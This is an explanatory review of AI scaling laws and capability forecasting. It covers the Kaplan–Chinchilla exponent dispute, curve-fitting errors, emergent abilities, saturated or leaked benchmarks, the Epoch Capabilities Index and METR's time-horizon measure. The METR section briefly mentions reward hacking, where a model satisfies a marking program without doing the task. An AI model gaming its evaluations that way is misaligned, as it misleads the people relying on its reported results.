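The law became influential because developers could use it to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a larger model must train on less data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters at OpenAI and concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, and the data only as the 0.27 power. "Big models may be more important than big data,"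 they wrote. Developers followed this guidance in building GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Gopher (280 billion) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion), all of which trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent by three methods. The methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and training data should grow about equally.

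Suppose the best model for some compute budget has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and the budget then grows 100-fold. Under Kaplan's exponent, the model should become 100^0.73, or about 29, times larger, with 3.5 times the data, giving 29 billion parameters and 69 billion tokens. With an exponent of 0.5, both grow tenfold, to 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. The gap between the recommended model sizes widens with scale, from a factor of about three at 100 times the compute to more than eight at 10,000 times.

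Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new exponent with Chinchilla. They predicted that a model several times smaller than Gopher, trained on far more text, would do better for the same compute. They then trained Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task. Their forecast was a real prediction because they had fitted the scaling law to much smaller models. However, they acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at Chinchilla's scale.

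### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the gap on Kaplan's training schedule, a plausible explanation, but two later studies found that the schedule accounted for little of it. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training goes on. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every model, so when they evaluated a run early, the learning rate had barely begun to fall. The loss was therefore higher than it would have been with a shorter schedule, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

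*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings can make up most of a small model's parameters but are a negligible share of a huge model's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 5.7 million parameters has only 1 million outside the embeddings, while one ten times larger has 41 million. A tenfold increase in total size therefore looks like a 41-fold increase, and the best model size seems to grow much faster than it does.

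To check that this was enough, they simulated training runs from Hoffmann's formula over Kaplan's range of sizes, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 without the embeddings. Giving each model several runs with matching schedules, as Hoffmann had done, raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann's explanation implied that it should fall.

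In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the procedure at a time, on two datasets.

| Procedure | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
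| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune each model size separately, with a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for each possible token. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was at least as long as the ideal training run for some small models. Those models needed extra data just to get past the warm-up, so the best amount of data seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly. The final step mainly concerned batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each adjustment. Kaplan's batches were so large that small models got only a few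 hundred adjustments.

Kaplan's team knew about the batch-size problem. Their raw exponent was 0.88, and adjusting for batch size lowered it to 0.73. They published both trends and recommended the adjusted one for predictions. When Porian and colleagues used well-tuned batch sizes but kept Kaplan's other choices, they got 0.72, close to the adjusted figure.

The two explanations agree that counting mattered most and that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. They differ on the warm-up, which Pearce and Song didn't identify. Porian's account is more convincing here because its experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and reproduced the raw exponent as well as the adjusted one. But the size of each step in the table may depend on the order of the changes.

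### A faulty fit in the Chinchilla paper

Hoffmann's own paper also contained an error. Besiroglu and colleagues checked its third method, which fits all five constants of the formula at once. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 points from a chart in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest.

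| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for model size, β/(α + β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter, at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

One warning sign was that the original paper gave a range of just 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the problem arose because the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. It stopped early because the team had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

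Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the third method gave smaller optimal model sizes than the other two, and they attributed this to a slight curve in the data and to how their fitting procedure treated outliers. The re-fit largely removed the discrepancy, so the cause was mostly a software problem, not the ones they had given. The error did little harm because they chose Chinchilla's size from the top of the range across the three methods, close to the results of the two sound ones.

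### Which changes were corrections?

Besiroglu's re-fit is a correction in the strict sense, since it changed neither the formula nor the question. The shorter warm-up and better tuning are also corrections, because Kaplan's claim was about the best model for a given budget, and badly tuned small models don't show which model is best.

The change in counting is partly a redefinition, because it includes the embedding parameters that Kaplan's team excluded from N. The team stated that exclusion and gave a reason for it, and by their definition the exponent was roughly right at the sizes they studied. But leaving out the last layer's compute was a mistake in a study of how to allocate compute, because a developer has to run those operations whether or not anyone counts them.

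The form of the curve changed too. Kaplan's formula had no E, so the whole loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.057. In Hoffmann's formula, only the part of the loss above E falls that way, with an exponent of 0.178 using the re-fitted constants. The two exponents describe different quantities, so the threefold difference between them doesn't mean that the loss falls three times as steeply. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's form to losses simulated from Hoffmann's law, they got 0.066 to 0.069, not far from Kaplan's 0.057. Adding E was a redefinition, though Kaplan's team had anticipated it by noting that the loss must level off before it reaches zero.

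The 0.73 exponent still fails as a forecast. For large models both ways of counting give the same total, so the two exponents conflict and only one can be right. Kaplan's team wrote that they expected their laws to break down by about 10^4 petaflop-days of compute (8.6 × 10^23 operations), give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's 5.8 × 10^23 falls within that range, so if Gopher were the only evidence, one could argue that the law had simply reached its stated limit. But Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the two recommendations at 10^21 operations, more than 80 times below the bottom of the range, and theirs clearly did better there too.

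Kaplan's broader claim, that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, held up much better than the advice on model size. Hoffmann and colleagues revised that advice in a way that lets readers judge both versions. They printed the old exponent next to the new ones and tested the new ones with a prediction about a model they had not yet trained. They also warned that the new exponents might be too high, because the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at the largest compute budgets.

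### How much depends on the fitting

Many scaling studies don't report enough for anyone to repeat this kind of check. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers. Of these, 45 gave a numerical law, but only 28 described their curve-fitting method and 19 provided their analysis code. Most didn't report any meaningful validation.

The survey team also re-fitted laws to three datasets while varying one choice at a time. Every choice they tried affected the result, including which models to include, how to set the learning rate and where to start the search for the best constants. For large budgets, the fitted optimum was below 18 tokens per parameter when they used only models with at most 18, and above 22 when they used only models with at least 22. In the data recovered from Hoffmann's chart, a search that started from Hoffmann's published constants ended close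 to them even though a wider search found a better fit, so a researcher who starts from a famous result can seem to confirm it.

A related problem arises when every model in a study has the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) took laws fitted to such models and tested them on models with other ratios. On average, Hoffmann's formula explained 78% of the variation in loss and Kaplan's explained 50%.

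Hoffmann's second method, which many leading laboratories have used, also has a flaw. For each budget, it fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and takes the lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the true curve is lopsided unless α equals β, so the parabola's lowest point is in the wrong place even when the data contain no noise. With evenly placed samples, the error is the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is right but every recommended size is wrong. Uneven sampling adds further errors. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommended about 60% too many tokens for the largest model, which would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. The loss changes little near the best allocation, so the exponent is hard to measure, but moderate mistakes waste little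 compute.

Errors matter more in forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that fitted at least as well as those found by the standard procedure. It then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the dataset, the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, the predicted dates for reaching that loss differ by 1.6 to 3.1 years. Part of the spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit, but on a simulated dataset, even fits within 1% of the best possible one gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

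The evidence for an exponent of 0.5, which means growing model size and data about equally, is still strong. Porian's experiments arrived at the same exponent from a different starting point, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's main results survive sizeable changes to the underlying data. The evidence is much weaker for any precise forecast of loss at several hundred times the scale of the largest run.

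### From loss to test scores

Kaplan's team had left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks. Most people who talk about scaling care about those tasks, so researchers began fitting laws to test scores as well. These laws have been much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data and found that scores, suitably transformed, closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Some irregularities come from all-or-nothing scoring, but others remain even with a carefully chosen metric.

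Loss tracks ability more closely under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work showing that the relationship holds even across different model designs, provided the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) likewise found that training data were the main influence on how loss on one text collection relates to loss on another. A forecaster comparing successive commercial models can't count on the data staying the same, since developers change them from one model to the next.

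Forecasters often predict scores in two steps, first the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, which means fitting two curves. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that this two-step method often matched the known scores better but predicted new ones worse than a direct fit of score to compute. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, on ten models, the two-step method predicted almost no progress and was off by 16 to 24 percentage points. This is probably because small models all score near the bottom on a hard test, so their results contain almost no information about how scores will rise later.

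Forecasts made without a scaling law did poorly too. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla's score of 67.6%, published in March 2022, was above both predictions.

### Reinforcement learning and time spent answering

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers apply it after pre-training, the stage of next-token prediction that Kaplan and Hoffmann studied. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) measures progress by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and fits an S-shaped curve:

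R(C) = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, Rmax is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model is halfway between them, and B sets the steepness. This claim differs from the pre-training law in that the metric is a pass rate instead of a loss, C counts only the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the curve has a ceiling that depends on the training method.

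Other researchers use a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that both forms explained over 99% of the variation in the observed range, on average. But the straight line can't hold indefinitely. If a pass rate of 40% rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, the line passes 100% after the sixth increase, which is impossible. The S-curve avoids this, but its ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, at budgets few researchers can afford. Forecasts from both laws were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and varied more in coding and planning. Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated much further for Chinchilla, to almost 200 times the largest budget in their second method.

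Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts at a question. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites evidence that performance rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, but concludes that no universal law exists because the techniques differ too much. This compute also cannot fully replace training. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that general-purpose models given large amounts of compute to answer questions still performed worse than models trained specifically to reason.

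The optimal size for a model also depends on how much compute is used to answer queries. Hoffmann's rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes both training and repeated answers in the compute budget, which favours training on more data than Hoffmann's rule recommends. The old rule wasn't wrong for the problem it addressed, which left out the compute needed to use the model.

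Researchers widened the term "scaling" before the press reported that gains from pre-training were slowing. Li's survey includes reinforcement-learning scaling laws from 2021 by Andy Jones and from 2023 by teams including Jacob Hilton and John Schulman. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues studied how performance scales with the compute a model uses to answer, and that September OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. The press reports followed in November. This order is evidence against the idea that anyone invented the new laws to explain away the reports, although the reports may well have made the wider use of "scaling" more popular.

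Sceptics can still argue that the law survived only because its variable changed. Someone who predicted in 2022 that larger pre-training runs would keep producing much better models can't count gains from reinforcement learning as a success, because that would splice a series about one input onto a series about another. If "scaling" covers any input that improves any score, the claim that scaling continues is almost impossible to refute.

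The evidence for a real second relationship comes from experiments in which pass rates rise in a regular way with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Developers can measure this whatever happens to pre-training. Slower gains wouldn't refute the original law, because it already predicts diminishing returns. On Besiroglu's constants, halving the part of the loss above E takes about 49 times the compute. Refuting the law would require showing that well-trained large models have a higher loss than the formula predicts, and disappointing performance on tasks doesn't show that.

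Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different forecasts. The pre-training law's record still includes all its predictions of loss, right and wrong. The laws for reinforcement learning and answering time are new claims about trends, so their records start when researchers published them.

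## Benchmark curves: scoring rules, saturated tests and their replacements

Forecasts of AI ability often predict scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark curve can jump or flatten even while the models improve steadily, because of the marking rule or because researchers have replaced one test with another.

### How a marking rule shapes a curve

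Under exact match, a common scoring rule, an answer earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer right with probability p^10. In the table below, each model makes half as many errors per token as the one before.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
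| 0.60 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.9875 | 0.125 | 0.88 |

The exact-match score starts near zero, climbs by about 25 percentage points with each of two halvings, and then slows. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would score zero more than half the time. A forecaster who saw only that zero might conclude that the model can't do the task, while one who counted wrong tokens would see progress. Both measures are legitimate, but a forecaster who predicts one and later reports the other has redefined the metric.

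### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, when performance jumped. The paper concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

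Flat curves had already misled people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the design change they had proposed.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule can make smooth improvement look like a jump. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, the ability to produce the longer answers appeared suddenly. The improvement became smooth when they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With extra test questions, even the smallest model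 beat chance under exact match. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula above predicts.

For other models they used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability and none otherwise. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those rules. Rescoring is better evidence because it keeps the outputs fixed. When the team rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created jumps in image models, for instance by giving credit only to reconstructed images whose error fell below a cut-off.

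Schaeffer and colleagues added that some jumps would appear by chance among so many combinations of task, metric and model family. They put the number at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and ten families) multiply to 88,000. They claimed that some of the reported emergent abilities were artefacts, without ruling out that language models can have such abilities.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss was improving while their scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise. Wei later replied to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what users care about. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that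 a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict a larger model's exact-match score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticised the formula that Schaeffer's team used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps. The formula divides the range of scores by the typical step from one model to the next. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is below the team's threshold, even though the last step looks like a jump.

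The case that the choice of metric produces jumps in arithmetic scores is convincing. But forecasters need to predict where a jump will happen, which is harder than explaining one afterwards.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tracked accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score on two exam-style tests, MMLU and C-Eval, over the course of models' training. All three began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level.

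The team then proposed redefining emergence in terms of loss instead of size. Under the new definition, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This may be more useful to forecasters, who can predict loss fairly well, but only after some model has crossed the threshold, because its location is unknown until then.

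Chance can also make a benchmark curve jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many sizes, some models had learned a general method and the rest had failed. The share that succeeded mostly rose gradually with size, but a curve through one model at each size could jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule hadn't created them. Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model more than once, so jumps in their results may be partly luck. For such tasks, it makes more sense to forecast the probability that the next model will succeed than the size at which the ability will appear.

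*Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, comes closest to meeting Wei's challenge. The method gives weak models help, such as part of a worked solution or the predictions of a stronger model, so that they score above zero. It then fits one curve to the scores as a function of compute and the amount of help, and sets the help to zero to forecast scores without it. In one test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a fit to models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 percentage points of the 25.9% scored by a model with a thousand times as much compute. A standard fit to the same models missed by 13 points.

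The large model already existed, and the researchers chose the form of the curve after looking at results for models of all sizes. The curve is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast about a model nobody had yet trained. It still suggests that some abilities seemed unpredictable because the tests were too hard to register early progress.

### Saturation, faulty tasks and leaks

A test can also become too easy to measure progress. It is saturated when its remaining tasks no longer distinguish the best systems. Some of those tasks may be impossible because the marking is wrong, and others may have leaked into the training data, so a model can answer them from memory.

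SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had both problems. It tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. It was itself a replacement for an earlier test, SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for faults. In February 2026 the company withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

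The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model that solved all the other tasks would score about 84%. The best score was already close to that, and a much higher one might have meant that a model had memorised solutions. OpenAI also concluded that leaks into training data were a growing problem.

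Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the test "Flawed" and notes that in February 2026 Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold, the program through which a model works on the tasks. Scores from before and after that upgrade should not be plotted on one curve without an adjustment.

Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, and concludes that half the apparent skill was leakage. That doesn't follow, because harder tasks would produce a gap even if nothing had leaked. Measuring the leakage would require testing the model on new tasks as difficult as those in Verified.

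### Humanity's Last Exam

By early 2025 leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with a much harder test of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents the test as the "final" academic benchmark of its kind. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, calls it "expert-level" instead.

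The best models in the January 2025 paper scored about 9%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The models had improved, but the test conditions had also changed. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) describes the exam as closed-book, with no external tools. Epoch AI notes that a quick internet search won't answer the questions, but a model with tools may be able to search at length or run calculations. Measuring how much of the roughly 65-point rise came from tools would require a score for Claude Fable 5.2 without them, under otherwise identical conditions.

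Scores started low partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They discarded any that leading models could already answer, according to AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 40% of a pool of questions, and their successes are unrelated. If the organisers remove every question the first model can answer, it will score 0% on the rest, while the second will still score 40%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the early rise could have happened without any gain in ability.

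Marking is a lesser problem. Scale AI uses another AI model to compare answers with the answer key, and warns that a different judging model or prompt could change the results slightly.

The organisers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it. This score can't be compared directly with Fable 5.2's, which was six points higher on January's exam, because both the model and the questions differ. Removing questions with wrong answer keys would tend to raise scores, while removing easy questions would lower them. To link the two versions, testers would need to run the same models on both, with the same tools.

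### Progress that seems to stop and restart

Replacing a test can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose the ability of the best model rises by one unit a year, and its chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The old test has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 5.

| Year | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
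| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 27% |
| 5 | 5 | 99% | 50% |
| 6 | 6 | over 99% | 73% |

Ability rose at the same rate throughout, but someone who kept using the old test would report that progress had almost stopped after year 3. If they switched to the new test that year, they would see scores rise from 12% to 73% in three years and might announce that progress had restarted. Joining the two curves would add an apparent fall from 95% to 12% at the switch.

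SWE-bench Verified seems to have hidden progress in this way. Its best score rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI dropped it. Over roughly the same period, from August 2025 to early February 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150.0 to 156.2, according to Epoch AI. That pace isn't far below the index's average since late 2024.

### Joining many tests into one scale

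The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to keep a single scale as individual tests are introduced and retired. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which relies on models that have taken more than one test. If the same models score 90% on one test and 30% on another, the second is harder. Researchers can then compare a model that took only the first with one that took only the second.

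The calculation estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties of all the tests together. It uses a formula like the one above, with an added factor a for how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−a(ability − difficulty))

A program adjusts all these values until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. It does not use the models' release dates, yet the estimated abilities of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time.

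The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving a. Epoch therefore fixes two values by convention, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If it had chosen 100 and 200, the same progress would be five times as many points a year.

A claim that progress doubled in speed depends on the formula, though not on those two numbers. Under the formula, each equal step in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given test by the same factor. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and turn a bend in the curve into a straight line.

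Other evidence supports using the ECI to rank models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built its own measure from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. This correlation is weaker evidence for any particular bend in the ECI, because two measures that both rise over time can correlate strongly even if only one of them bends. ECI scores also differ between data vintages, so *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used a frozen copy of the scores from April 2026.

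### Finding the bend

Epoch AI dated the speed-up in the ECI after the data were in. In its first analysis, it used the 17 models that had set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards.

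Two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured the bent line over a straight one. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line scored better 90% of the time on one criterion and about 80% on the other. But the criteria probably overstate the evidence, because searching through 5,000 dates gives a curve more freedom than they usually allow for. Epoch's 90% interval ran from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up. The data therefore supported some acceleration much more strongly than a particular month. Epoch later corrected the way it joined the two lines, which moved the bend by one day, and explained the change in a note.

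In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a stricter test, comparing eight curves on four measures. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months, a period chosen in advance. It found a speed-up on every measure except WeirdML V2, which tests machine-learning tasks under tight limits on attempts and tools. That may be because developers hadn't trained models for such conditions, or because the test had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training, so the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

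The latest estimate, based on data from 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. Epoch AI now separates the two groups with a hand-made list of early reasoning models instead of searching for a date. It counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model and leaves out everything released before 2023. The ratio of the two slopes has grown from about 1.9 to 2.3, but the sample, the form of the curve and the date of the data have also changed.

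New models allow a fairer test of the first analysis. In the September data, the record at the end of 2025 was 155.1, set by GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December. Extending the first analysis's faster slope from that record gives 162.7 for 9 June 2026, and extending the slower one gives 159.2. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, only 0.2 below the faster prediction. No model in Epoch's data had beaten that score by 1 September, when the two predictions were 166.2 and 161.1, so the record was now closer to the slower line. The June comparison follows Epoch's practice of fitting its lines to record-setting models on their release dates, but the result still depends heavily on the date chosen.

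Epoch's current trend line reaches about 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a record on that date. Readers can check this forecast against new models, as long as the new scores are still comparable with the September version of the index.

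## METR's time horizon: a trend whose measuring instrument keeps changing

The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary scale, so a gain of ten points means little to anyone outside the field. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring a model's ability by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and its chart spread widely. METR has since changed many of the tasks, switched its testing software, fixed an error in its curve fitting and run short of tasks hard enough for the newest models. Its estimates of the doubling time now range from three months to more than six, depending on the version of the measure and the starting year.

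### How METR measures a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. It did this for 29% of the tasks in version 1.1, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

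These people start with no background knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the marking program without doing the task. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

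p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

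A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, and the slope gives the doubling time. METR includes only models that were the best of their time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the result.

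The first version used 170 tasks and covered models released from 2019 (GPT-2) to early 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. It also noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, though this was based on few models.

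### Version 1.1

In January 2026 METR announced a new version of its task set, with 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the description or estimated human time of another 53. That left 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new set. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

The main purpose of the new version was to measure strong models better, and it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had actual human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 in the old set.

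METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. Some were no longer available, some would have needed extensive changes to the program that lets them use tools, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. The effect on the doubling time depends on the starting year:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, 1.0 | Growth per year, 1.1 |
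|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days (spliced) | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |

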